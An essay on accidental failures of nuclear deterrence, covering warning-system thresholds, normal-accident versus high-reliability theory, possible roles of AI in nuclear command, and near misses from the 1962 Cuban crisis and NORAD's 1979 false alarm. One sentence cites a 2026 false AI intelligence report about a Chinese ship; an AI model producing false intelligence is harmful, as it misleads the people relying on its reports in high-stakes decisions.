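# How deterrence between states that use AI could fail by accident

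## What it means for deterrence to fail by accident

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the other side that it would lose more than it gained. A state can do this by denial, which makes an attack unlikely to succeed, or by punishment, which threatens harm that would outweigh the gains of even a successful attack. *Great power escalation dynamics* (O'Mahoney, 2026) describes both as they apply between nuclear-armed states. Armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work that used to need human intelligence, to the sensors, intelligence offices and command posts that support these threats. Deterrence fails by accident when an error leads to a war that no government set out to fight, for example when a faulty computer reports missiles that are not there or one side misreads the other's patrol. In an ordinary failure, a government weighs the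 likely losses and decides to attack anyway.

A deterrent threat works by influencing someone's judgment. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, noted that this person is usually assumed to be "the rational calculator in full control of his faculties and his forces". But a leader who wrongly believes that missiles are on the way no longer sees a choice between war and peace, and a leader whose forces act without orders cannot keep the peace by choosing it. The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004), in *Nuclear Dangers in South Asia*, writes that military organizations and civilian bureaucracies, not statesmen, run the weapons. He argues that stable deterrence requires states to avoid both preventive and accidental nuclear war, keep forces that can survive a first strike, and keep the weapons away from terrorists.

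### Four routes to war

In a deliberate attack, a government knows that it is starting or widening a war and expects to benefit. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph from the American research institute RAND, gives Germany's 1940 invasion of Norway as an example. Deterrence is meant to prevent such decisions.

Accidental war is war set off by a malfunction, a false alarm or an unauthorized act. The closest example in the RAND monograph comes from a war that had already begun. On August 24, 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. A false alarm is a warning of an attack that is not happening. In May 1998, days before Pakistan's first nuclear tests, senior intelligence officers told the prime minister that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about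 to strike the test site. Sagan leaves open whether the officers believed it.

Unauthorized use happens when somebody below the national leadership fires without orders. The American Revolutionary War opened in 1775 with a shot at Lexington that neither commander ordered, and nobody knows who fired it. Schelling had to take his nuclear example from a novel, Peter Bryant's *Red Alert*, in which an American bomber general schemes to commit the country to a war. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) separates such acts from mishaps and from "misinformed" war, in which leaders act on false information. All three count as accidental war in the broad sense, but they need different remedies, since a lock on a warhead can stop a rogue officer but not a president who believes a false report.

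In inadvertent escalation, one side acts deliberately but widens the conflict by crossing a line it did not know the other side held. In late 1950, United Nations forces drove into North Korea, and their leaders considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China did intervene, and the war lasted two more years. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, had provoked Beijing. Later work on Chinese records points instead to the crossing of the 38th parallel, much farther south, so even scholars with decades of hindsight had misplaced the line.

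The political scientist Barry Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, applied this idea to a conventional war in Europe. NATO would have attacked Soviet air-defense radars and hunted Soviet submarines in the Arctic Ocean, including some that carried the missiles Moscow was counting on for retaliation. NATO commanders would have considered these ordinary conventional operations. But Soviet leaders, losing their radars and their retaliatory force at once, might have thought a nuclear first strike was beginning and used their weapons while they still had them. Posen later said in an interview, Filipoff's *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*, that attacks on the submarines turned the conventional phase of the war "into the first phase of a counterforce nuclear attack", meaning an attack on the other side's nuclear forces.

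*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) lists the three causes that Posen identified: the security dilemma, in which measures that a state takes for its own defense threaten its rival; the confusion of war; and military doctrines that favor the offensive. Posen's case remains a prediction. Supporters of the American naval strategy thought that the threat to the submarines helped to deter a Soviet attack, and Posen told Filipoff that he knew of no archival research that would settle the matter. But the mechanism still exists. In 2019 the Pentagon acknowledged that strikes on command centers for China's conventional missiles could inadvertently degrade its nuclear command too and create pressure to use the weapons or lose them, according to Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*.

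Threats do little to prevent accidental escalation, because nobody is choosing to escalate. *Dangerous Thresholds* concludes that deterrence cannot work until an adversary learns where the threshold is, and states have reasons not to reveal it. For example, Soviet leaders could hardly have announced that their submarine force was weak, although an American professor could publish an article about it.

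### How an accident becomes a war

Schelling's central claim was that decisions, not accidents, cause wars, though an accident can trigger such a decision. A leader alarmed by an accident compares a war that his own side starts with a worse one that the enemy may be about to start.

Schelling did not put this comparison in symbols, but it is easy to do. Let *L* be the loss in a war that a leader's own side starts, *M* the larger loss in a war that the enemy starts, and *p* the probability that the enemy will strike if the leader waits. He loses *L* if he strikes and *p* × *M* on average if he waits, so striking looks like the cautious choice once *p* is greater than *L*/*M*. If a surprise attack would destroy most of his forces, so that *M* is four times *L*, any probability above one in four is enough. If his forces can survive an attack, *M* is barely larger than *L*, and he would have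 to be almost certain that the enemy will strike.

Schelling distinguished systems that are prone to accidents from systems that are prone to accidental *war*. Keeping bombers in the air around the clock may well cause more crashes, but it also means that part of the force cannot be caught on the ground. A commander with an ambiguous warning can therefore wait, and the enemy, knowing this, has a little less reason to fear a hasty attack. But much of what deters a rival from attacking a state also makes the rival afraid of being attacked first if it waits, and a rival in a panic feels both fears.

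*Dangerous Thresholds* treats accidental escalation as something to manage rather than deter. This conflicts less with Schelling than it appears to, because the two accounts mostly concern different moments. A threat can't prevent a navigation error, but it can still influence what a government chooses to do an hour later.

### From sensor to order

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and communications through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The American system is the best documented, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that it includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) follows a warning through these systems.

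Infrared satellites will probably detect the heat of a missile launch first. Ground radars, including those in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, can then track the missiles in flight. The system requires evidence from independent kinds of sensor, so that one faulty instrument cannot raise the alarm alone. Officers assess the data and confer by secure line. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, they move to a missile attack conference, which connects the president, the secretary of defense and the senior commanders. The president chooses among prepared strike options and proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps on or near him. The Pentagon's command center then sends a short encrypted message to the forces. Crews check its codes and must act in pairs, and nobody can recall a land-based missile after launch.

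All of this has to happen while the incoming missiles are in flight. Missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). Analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide.

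The response takes time as well. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, puts the launch process at two minutes for American land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines, leaving 18 to 28 minutes of the half hour for everything else. Missiles must also get clear of their silos. A 1975 RAND report in a collection from the National Security Archive (2019) estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. In a submarine attack that takes fifteen minutes, that would leave about eight minutes for detection, assessment, the conferences and the decision.

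These deadlines come largely from a choice of strategy. Launch on warning means firing in response to signs of an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. Its attraction is that land-based missiles get away before the enemy can destroy them in their silos. A president who is prepared to absorb the attack can wait for actual explosions and answer with submarines, provided that the chain of command survives. A president who wants to save the silos has to decide on the word of the sensors. A Strategic Air Command history from 1968 suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles, and the Carter and Reagan administrations wrote the option into the war plan. Washington now keeps its intentions vague on purpose. Hays writes that current plans contain elements of launching on warning, launching after the first detonations and riding out the attack.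 (The labels are slippery. Hays uses "launch under attack" for firing after the first detonations, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative uses it for firing before the warheads arrive.)

### False alarms against missed attacks

Every warning system has a threshold, such as an amount of heat or a number of radar tracks, that sets off the alarm. If engineers lower it, the system will catch more real attacks but also produce more false alarms from sunlight, satellites and broken parts. Raising it has the opposite effect. Better sensors can make both errors less common, but engineers still have to trade one against the other. American nuclear doctrine contains a similar tension, which Hays calls the "always/never rule". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise.

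Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, about 99 in 100 alarms will be false. In a severe crisis, when leaders put the chance of attack that day at one in a thousand, the same alarm has about a nine-in-ten chance of being real. An officer who believes a false warning in a crisis may therefore be reasoning as soundly as one who dismisses an identical warning in a quiet year.

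Schelling saw that the ability to react quickly makes a commander's choice worse. A force that can fire within fifteen minutes may deter very well, but at every warning its commander must risk either starting a war by mistake or losing the means to retaliate. Schelling preferred to spend money on forces that depend less on warning.

### Can organizations prevent such accidents?

Two schools of thought disagree on how far good management can prevent accidents with hazardous technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the pessimistic theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published it in 1984 as *Normal Accidents*. Perrow calls an accident "normal" when the structure of a system makes it inevitable, even if rare, because failures interact in unforeseen ways.

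Two properties of a system together produce this kind of accident. Interactive complexity means that the system's parts can affect one another in ways its operators do not expect or see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that operators have little chance to intervene. Perrow's examples show why both are needed. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can wait. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand fairly well how its parts interact. Sagan's account of India and Pakistan is a mixed case. Their arsenals were small and not complex, but short distances and flight times coupled the two sides tightly.

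Perrow distrusted adding safeguards as a remedy, because each one is another component with its own faults and its own connections to the rest of the system. In 1966 a piece of metal that designers had added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit for safety came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Backups can also hide a fault until several have built up, or tempt managers to run the system harder. A single fault can also disable or mislead several safeguards that were thought independent, as when two sensors feed the same defective computer. This is called a common-cause failure. Perrow also argued that complex systems need operators who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need operators who strictly follow procedure, and that no organization can fully provide both.

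Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin asked instead why some organizations do dangerous work all day and hardly ever have a disaster. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electric utility. A high-reliability organization, as they use the term, relies on training, redundancy and a culture of safety to run a hazardous system with very few accidents. On a carrier's flight deck, people constantly check one another's work, and a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt a landing. When the tempo rises, authority moves to whoever knows the problem, then returns to the hierarchy afterward, which is a direct reply to Perrow's dilemma.

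The two theories predict different safety records. On Perrow's view, serious accidents and close calls should keep happening in a complex, tightly coupled system however hard people work at safety, and some should begin in the safeguards. The high-reliability school expects backups to catch errors while they are small, and organizations to learn from them. Near misses, incidents that could have led to disaster if one or more further things had gone wrong, are hard to use as evidence because each side can cite them as support. *Dangerous Thresholds* reads Sagan's history of American nuclear accidents both ways, finding it encouraging that none spun out of control and sobering that they happened at all. The details of how each near miss stopped matter most, and Sagan used them to test the theories on the American nuclear force.

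The literature sometimes blurs the dispute. The National Academies' chapter calls unforeseeable accidents inherent in complex systems, but adds that good checks and redundancy can make some complex systems safer than simple ones. Hays cites *Normal Accidents* as the seminal study of how high-reliability organizations achieve safety, which is nearly the opposite of the book's thesis. The Berkeley findings also may not fully apply to nuclear command. A carrier crew lands real aircraft every day and finds out at once whether its habits work, whereas warning crews can rehearse but have never had a real nuclear attack to practice on.

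### Where AI comes in

AI can enter this chain at four places: sensing, intelligence analysis, decision support and the release of weapons. Its nuclear use is clearest in sensing. Thirty specialists who met in Washington in February 2025 understood that AI was already present in early warning and signals processing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). The American software that combines warning data from several command centers uses the older, rule-based kind of AI, which gives the same answer to the same input, and engineers can trace why. Neural networks, which pick out patterns from training data, are harder to explain and reproduce, as Messmer points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). The Federation thought the United States was likely exploring newer machine learning for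 nuclear forces, but could not tell whether the country was considering generative AI.

In intelligence analysis, software can sift intercepts, images and reports. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are a natural fit for this work. They are trained on text and can answer questions and write reports. The false AI intelligence report about a Chinese ship in 2026 is an example of this use.

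A decision-support system helps a person decide by gathering, ranking or interpreting information, or by proposing actions. Messmer wrote in 2025 that most military AI was of this type, and cited Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, whose operators reportedly had too little time to check its output. The evidence about nuclear uses is mostly about intentions. The head of US Strategic Command told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions. In January 2026, Hays still discussed such uses largely as future possibilities.

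Some conventional air defenses, such as the Patriot missile system, can already engage targets automatically under human supervision. Strategic Command promises to keep a human in the loop for American nuclear weapons, meaning that a system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. How well this safeguard works depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Psychologists have measured this bias in experiments.

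Messmer thinks that AI in warning systems could give leaders more time to de-escalate by making analysis faster and fuller, and Hays expects that combining data from many sensors could reduce false alarms. Some of the specialists in Washington feared that quick analysis would instead encourage quick decisions and leave less time. Johnson (2025) agrees in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, and illustrates the danger with an imaginary war in the Taiwan Strait in 2030, in which AI advice on both sides turns a collision at sea into a nuclear exchange within 48 hours. The scenario shows how this could happen but is not evidence of how likely it is.

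Faster assessment gives the president more time only if that time isn't used up at another stage, which depends more on doctrine than on software. Messmer also notes that hardly any data exist from real nuclear crises, so developers must train a model on other data and hope that what it learns carries over. The promise of fewer false alarms can obscure a risk of combining sensors. Satellites and radars provide a check on each other because they fail for different reasons, but if one model interprets both, a single fault in it can make both appear to show an attack that isn't happening.

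## Command and warning incidents in the Cuban missile crisis, 1962

On October 14, 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet crews installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On October 22, President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade and warned that any nuclear missile fired from Cuba would bring "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union" (quoted in Hallsell, 2021, *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963*). The warning was a deterrent threat, but it also meant that a false report of a single missile launch from Cuba could, if leaders believed it, commit the United States to general nuclear war. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on October 28 to withdraw the missiles.

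American forces went to DEFCON 3, two steps above peacetime on a five-step scale of readiness. According to the American Historical Association, air-defense commanders spread 155 interceptors (fighters meant to shoot down bombers) across 20 bases. Many of these fighters carried nuclear weapons.

In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan used the crisis to test Perrow's theory of normal accidents against the high-reliability theory of the Berkeley researchers. He looked at whether backups had caught errors early or had produced errors of their own. Perrow's theory also implied that the people responsible for a mishap would have reasons to keep quiet about it. Nuclear command was a favorable case for the high-reliability theory because it had ample money and a disciplined workforce, and everyone in it would suffer from a failure. Sagan makes a similar point in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*,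 his published debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, where he calls the United States "a tough test" for a pessimist about military organizations because its forces are professional and under firm civilian control.

### Alarms from New Jersey and Minnesota

The large American warning radars faced north, toward the Soviet Union, so none could detect a missile coming from Cuba. The Air Force hurriedly turned three other radars south in a program called Falling Leaves. Sagan thought the program was a good test of the two theories because no scholar had studied it and they predicted different records for it. *Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly, 2012) reproduces long passages of Sagan's account.

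The radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, began watching Cuba on October 24. A second, at Laredo, Texas, joined it only on the night of October 28, with poorly trained contractor crews and no quick way to test whether it was working. The third, at Thomasville, Alabama, started on October 30 and was out of action for more than 16 percent of the emergency. Its classified messages at first took over two hours to reach headquarters. The crews expected at most about five minutes between detecting a missile and its impact in the southern United States.

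On October 26 an American Titan II missile on a test flight from Florida appeared without warning on the radar screens at Moorestown. The crew took a few tense minutes to work out that it was heading southeast, away from the United States. Pentagon officials had already realized that such launches might alarm Soviet forces in Cuba, and had postponed one that would have crossed the island, but nobody had thought of the new American radars. An Air Defense Command colonel flew to Florida to arrange advance notice of test launches, which apparently caused no further alarms.

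Two days later the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) received a report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had loaded a test tape simulating an attack. Officers discovered the mistake only when no explosion followed, according to Connor's *Military `bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*, a newspaper report on Sagan's research. Aspects of History's *Nuclear Near Misses* reports that a satellite rose over the horizon in the direction of Cuba while the tape was running, so the crew saw a real object and a simulated attack at the same time. Later that day radar operators picked up an unidentified track over Georgia, which also turned out to be a satellite, according to *Falling Leaves (radar network)*.

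The radars at Laredo and Thomasville were supposed to provide an independent check, but neither was yet in service when the Tampa report came in. Officers learned that the report was false by waiting for an explosion that never came. Waiting carried little strategic risk in this case, because one warhead on Tampa could not have destroyed the American ability to retaliate. A tape that simulated hundreds of missiles would have put the officers under far more pressure.

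The official after-action report on Falling Leaves mentioned no serious false warnings and recommended setting up the same system in any future crisis. Sagan then read the log books and interviewed the crews, and found at least three false warnings.

The other well-known false alarm began around midnight on October 25, when a guard at an air-defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, fearing it was a saboteur. The shots set off alarms across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, as Sagan explained in Racket's *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, a wiring mistake set off the klaxon that signaled a Soviet attack. Pilots started their engines. An officer telephoned Duluth, learned there was no attack, and drove onto the runway with his lights flashing, shouting at the pilots not to launch. Commanders had told them that there would be no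 practice alerts at DEFCON 3, so they took the klaxon to mean war. One pilot, Dan Barry, recalled in MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII* that he had never flown with a nuclear weapon aboard and almost expected to see missiles coming in.

Air Defense Command's own history, *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis, October-December 1962*, by McMullen, Volan and colleagues, also describes the intruder as "probably a bear" but places the misunderstood klaxon at Duluth. The squadron there could not identify the signal and sent its alert aircraft toward takeoff, then recalled them before any left the ground. Crews at both bases may have reacted to the same alarm, or one account may have the wrong airfield. Early documents support the Duluth account, while a pilot who was there supports the Volk account. In both accounts, crews misread an alarm and prepared nuclear-capable fighters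 for takeoff, and somebody stopped them in time.

### Missiles and aircraft outside the usual rules

The designers of the Minuteman, a new land-based missile, required launch commands from two separate control centers so that the crew of one center could not start a war alone. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, builders had finished only one center when General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, told the local commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch the first ten missiles anyway. Andrus had his airmen wire the critical part of a second control unit into the existing center, which let a double crew in one room turn four keys at once. The first missile went on alert on the afternoon of October 27, before contractors had finished their tests.

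The new arrangement required the same number of keys but no longer kept the people holding them apart. Sagan told a scientific conference, as Connor reported, that officers had "jerry-rigged" the missiles so that they could launch them on their own, and that someone altered the evidence before investigators arrived. Hallsell, the historian of the Malmstrom missile wing, writes that the improvisation came from the top of Strategic Air Command and included some precautions. Crews closed the heavy silo lids, locked them by hand and disconnected the charges that would have blown them open. A missile launched by accident would have exploded in its silo. For an intentional launch, maintenance men would have had to reconnect the charges and then get away as fast as they could.

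While those lids stayed disconnected, turning four keys would not have sent a missile to the Soviet Union. That weakens the most alarming reading of Sagan's finding. But the airmen had replaced a tested safeguard with one they had just invented, on a weapon that had not been fully tested. Andrus later admitted to being nervous, and said that being 99 percent sure there would be no inadvertent launch was not good enough.

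On the same day, Captain Charles Maultsby got lost on the way back from the North Pole. He was flying a U-2 to collect radioactive air from Soviet nuclear tests, a routine mission that continued through the crisis. The northern lights kept him from using the stars to find his position accurately, and around noon Washington time he crossed into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka Peninsula, opposite Alaska. Soviet fighters took off from two bases to intercept him but could not shoot him down. American eavesdroppers followed the chase by listening to Soviet air-defense communications, but they could not tell him what they knew because their ability to listen in was secret. Navigators instead told him to turn until he saw Orion's Belt off his right wingtip. The National Security Archive (2008) published documents about the flight gathered by the journalist Michael Dobbs.

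Two American F-102 fighters took off from Alaska to bring Maultsby home and intercept the Soviet aircraft. Ground crews had replaced their conventional missiles with nuclear ones when the squadron went to DEFCON 3, according to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*. The pilots could decide for themselves whether to fire, according to a Nuclear Age Peace Foundation list of mishaps drawn largely from Sagan's book. Maultsby ran out of fuel, glided for nearly an hour and landed safely. More than an hour and a half after his plane had entered Soviet airspace, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, learned that it was missing. He told Kennedy four minutes later.

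Nobody had considered how the decision to continue the polar flights would interact with the decision to switch the fighters to nuclear missiles. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have taken the intruding plane for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step".

### Submarine B-59

The best-known near miss of the crisis also happened on October 27. Four Soviet diesel submarines had left the Arctic for Cuba at the start of the month, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. American warships hunted them and dropped practice depth charges to signal them to surface.

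In the popular story, depth charges were exploding around the submarine B-59 when three of its officers voted on whether to fire its nuclear torpedo, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, vetoed the launch. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) repeats this version. Early press reports from a 2002 conference in Havana differed slightly. In one of them, Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, cannot reach Moscow and orders his men to prepare the torpedo. Arkhipov points out that they may fire it only if the hull is breached, which has not happened, and the submarine then surfaces.

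Later testimony places Savitsky's call for the nuclear torpedo after B-59 had surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022) published Arkhipov's only known public account, from 1997, and remarks from a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines. B-59 surfaced that night because its batteries were empty. Savitsky and Arkhipov climbed to the conning tower and met searchlights, aircraft passing 20 to 30 meters overhead and bursts of cannon fire. Ketov said that Savitsky, believing war had begun, called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. But a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. Nobody passed the order to the officer in charge of the torpedo.

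The evidence for this account is uneven. American deck logs confirm that ships used practice depth charges and that the submarine surfaced. Ketov said that Savitsky gave the order, but he was not aboard B-59. Three crew members agree with him, but they did not witness the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov witnessed it, but he was trying to protect the navy's reputation. He did not mention his own part, and he described the dive only as something a commander could have ordered "instinctively, without contemplation". A report that the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962 omitted the incident. Savitsky probably called for the torpedo, but this is not certain. The Archive's reconstruction does not include a vote.

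This matters for the dispute between the two theories. A formal veto would have been a safeguard working as intended, with one officer's consent serving as a check on another's judgment. In Ketov's version, the outcome depended on a man being in the way and on a senior officer who happened to be aboard and had not yet gone below. With a few seconds' difference, the captain would have been underwater and unable to see that the Americans were only signaling. Deterrence could not have restrained him then, because he thought the war it was supposed to prevent had already started.

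### Why Sagan sided with Perrow

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this record better. He found that errors came from people doing ordinary jobs, such as testing missiles, sampling air and guarding a fence, that unexpectedly affected the warning system or the other side's view of American intentions. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, Strategic Air Command secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of ten test missiles, then launched the tenth over the Pacific on its original schedule. Sagan told Connor that nobody responsible had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and misread the launch.

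Several of the incidents also began in safety measures. Falling Leaves, which was meant to give warning, produced the false reports from Cuba, and the sabotage alarm, meant to protect the air defenses, nearly sent fighters into the air. Sagan develops this argument furthest with a later accident, the crash of a B-52 bomber carrying hydrogen bombs near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. Such bombers patrolled there as a backup for the early-warning radar, so that if headquarters lost contact with the base, a crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. But the backup could itself have caused the false alarm it was meant to rule out. If the bomber had hit the radar, or one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, headquarters would have lost contact just as it would have in a Soviet attack.

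Sagan later applied the idea to guards at nuclear plants in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which warns that more security forces may produce less security. Each new guard is another possible traitor, guards may relax because they assume a colleague is watching, and managers who feel safer may take bigger risks. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, found some evidence of additional side effects of this kind at American plants after 2001. But he pointed out, as Sagan acknowledged, that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that extra guards may still bring a substantial benefit. Similarly, the Falling Leaves radars produced the false report about Tampa, but without them there would have been no warning of a real missile from Cuba.

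Sagan's most damaging evidence concerns what the military recorded afterward. Besides the clean report on Falling Leaves, the official history of Maultsby's unit described his flight as "100 per cent successful". The Air Force had still not published its investigation of the flight in 2008. Some omissions can be explained without a cover-up. McMullen and colleagues called the safety record of the bases to which the interceptors had dispersed "excellent", a few pages after describing the klaxon incident. They were counting damaged aircraft, and the fighters had not left the ground, so they classed the incident with the bear as a security matter.

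Rewards can have the same effect, as the Malmstrom case shows. Hallsell (2022) writes in *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* that the Minuteman's success in the crisis helped persuade McNamara to approve a force of 1,000 missiles. Officers whose workaround had contributed to that result had little reason to present the workaround as a warning.

### The case for high reliability

No nuclear weapon was used in an attack or detonated by accident during the crisis, and several errors stopped well short of that. In its own assessment, the Defense Department praised the armed forces for "an exemplary degree of professional competence and skill". The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory notes that this fits an optimistic view, in which the close calls were either manageable or so unlikely to cause a disaster that they did not endanger the whole system.

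There is detailed evidence for that view too. The Moorestown crew correctly identified the Titan II without help from a second radar, and changes to the notification of test launches were under way by the next day. Officers altered the klaxons at Duluth after the false alarm. McNamara recalled another U-2 that was on its way to the Pole and stopped the sampling flights. Sagan himself counted the handling of the Titan as good news and an example of rapid learning. Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, also objected to how Sagan had framed the debate, replying in 1994 that his group had described how some organizations achieve unusual safety and had never promised that good management would prevent every accident.

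La Porte reasonably objects to any test that counts every error as evidence against his side. But in 1962 commanders corrected each fault after it had surprised them, and the next surprise had a different cause. For example, advance notice of test launches solved the problem of October 26 but did not address the test tape and satellites behind the problem of October 28. This pattern is closer to Perrow's prediction, although two weeks of evidence from one crisis cannot show how often such a sequence would end in war.

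Sagan, who did not blame incompetence, wrote that the organizations had performed worse than people knew but "with more success than we should have reasonably expected" (quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

### What the crisis itself changed

False warnings also occur in quiet times. According to the National Security Archive, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon in 1960 and generated a report of a missile attack, which officers quickly recognized as false. The alert in October 1962 changed how people interpreted errors and what those errors could lead to. Pilots who might otherwise have taken a klaxon for a drill had orders to treat it as real, and fighters with nuclear missiles were launched in response to a lost aircraft. Soviet crews were making similar adjustments. Savitsky misread searchlights and gunfire after weeks at sea in extreme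 heat with failing equipment, conditions that the National Security Archive (2012) documented.

Crisis measures were also new to the people carrying them out. Some of the fighters at Volk Field had moved there on the day of the false alarm, and the base normally operated fully only in summer. Strategic Air Command dispersed its bombers on October 23 with little or no warning to the air-defense forces, and eight of them landed at Duluth as "a complete surprise" to the airport. More seriously, according to McMullen and colleagues, the regional air-defense command did not have all the bombers' wartime routes, which it needed to let them pass safely. In a real alert, American interceptors might have met American bombers without recognizing them. Each command had a plan for its own dispersal, but they had not coordinated these plans in practice.

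Finally, the crisis brought unrelated faults close together and left commanders less time for each. Because Maultsby's commander was dealing with the loss of another U-2, which Soviet forces had shot down over Cuba that day, he did not know that his pilot had gone to the Pole until headquarters called to demand an explanation. A spy plane over Siberia, nuclear-armed fighters in the air and a new type of missile going on alert the same afternoon could have looked to Moscow like parts of one plan, although the Americans had decided on each separately and for a different reason.

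## The American false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

The simulated attack behind the false Tampa report of 1962 appeared on the screen of one radar station. By 1979 a similar mistake could appear at every major American command post at once. NORAD had begun connecting its warning systems through computers inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, in 1972. Its two most serious false alarms of this period started in those computers, while the satellites and radars worked correctly. Neither occurred during a crisis like the one over Cuba, although relations with Moscow were bad and getting worse.

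*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by two senators who investigated the alarms (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes the warning system. Four command posts watched for an attack: NORAD's own, the Strategic Air Command headquarters in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command center, and an alternate center in Maryland. The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their data to all four. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, which sent its analysis to the other three posts. An officer in Nebraska could therefore compare two displays for submarine missiles, one showing what the sensors had detected and the other showing NORAD's analysis.

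When something looked like a launch, the duty officers held a telephone call known as a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff joined a threat assessment conference, and commanders could take first steps to protect their forces. The last stage was the missile attack conference with the president, which nobody had ever called.

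### Simulated missiles on live screens

On November 9, 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive. The display looked like an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and missile silos. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) points out that the warning also appeared at more than one command post, which seemed to rule out a local fault. But the screens matched only because NORAD's computers automatically passed their warnings to the other centers, which spread one error to all of them.

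Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the incident in a report to President Jimmy Carter. The report survives in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), with a cover note by Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the data were false, and they began the procedures for a mass attack. An operations officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon noticed contradictions, because they could see the sensor data directly. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the satellites were working and had detected no launches, and the radars had picked up no missiles.

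According to Brown, officers dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took eight minutes and that the test data ran for three minutes.

By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war. Neither the president nor the secretary of defense was aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been involved and that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says instead that American bombers and missiles were on full alert. Brown had reasons to reassure the president, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the people involved, so his account is probably more accurate.

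NORAD was testing new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Reporters heard instead that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. Investigators worked on the problem for four months. In a March 1980 letter that the Archive has published, General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote that the investigators could not reproduce the precise failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

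NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money. After the alarm, the Air Force built a test facility outside the mountain for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office.

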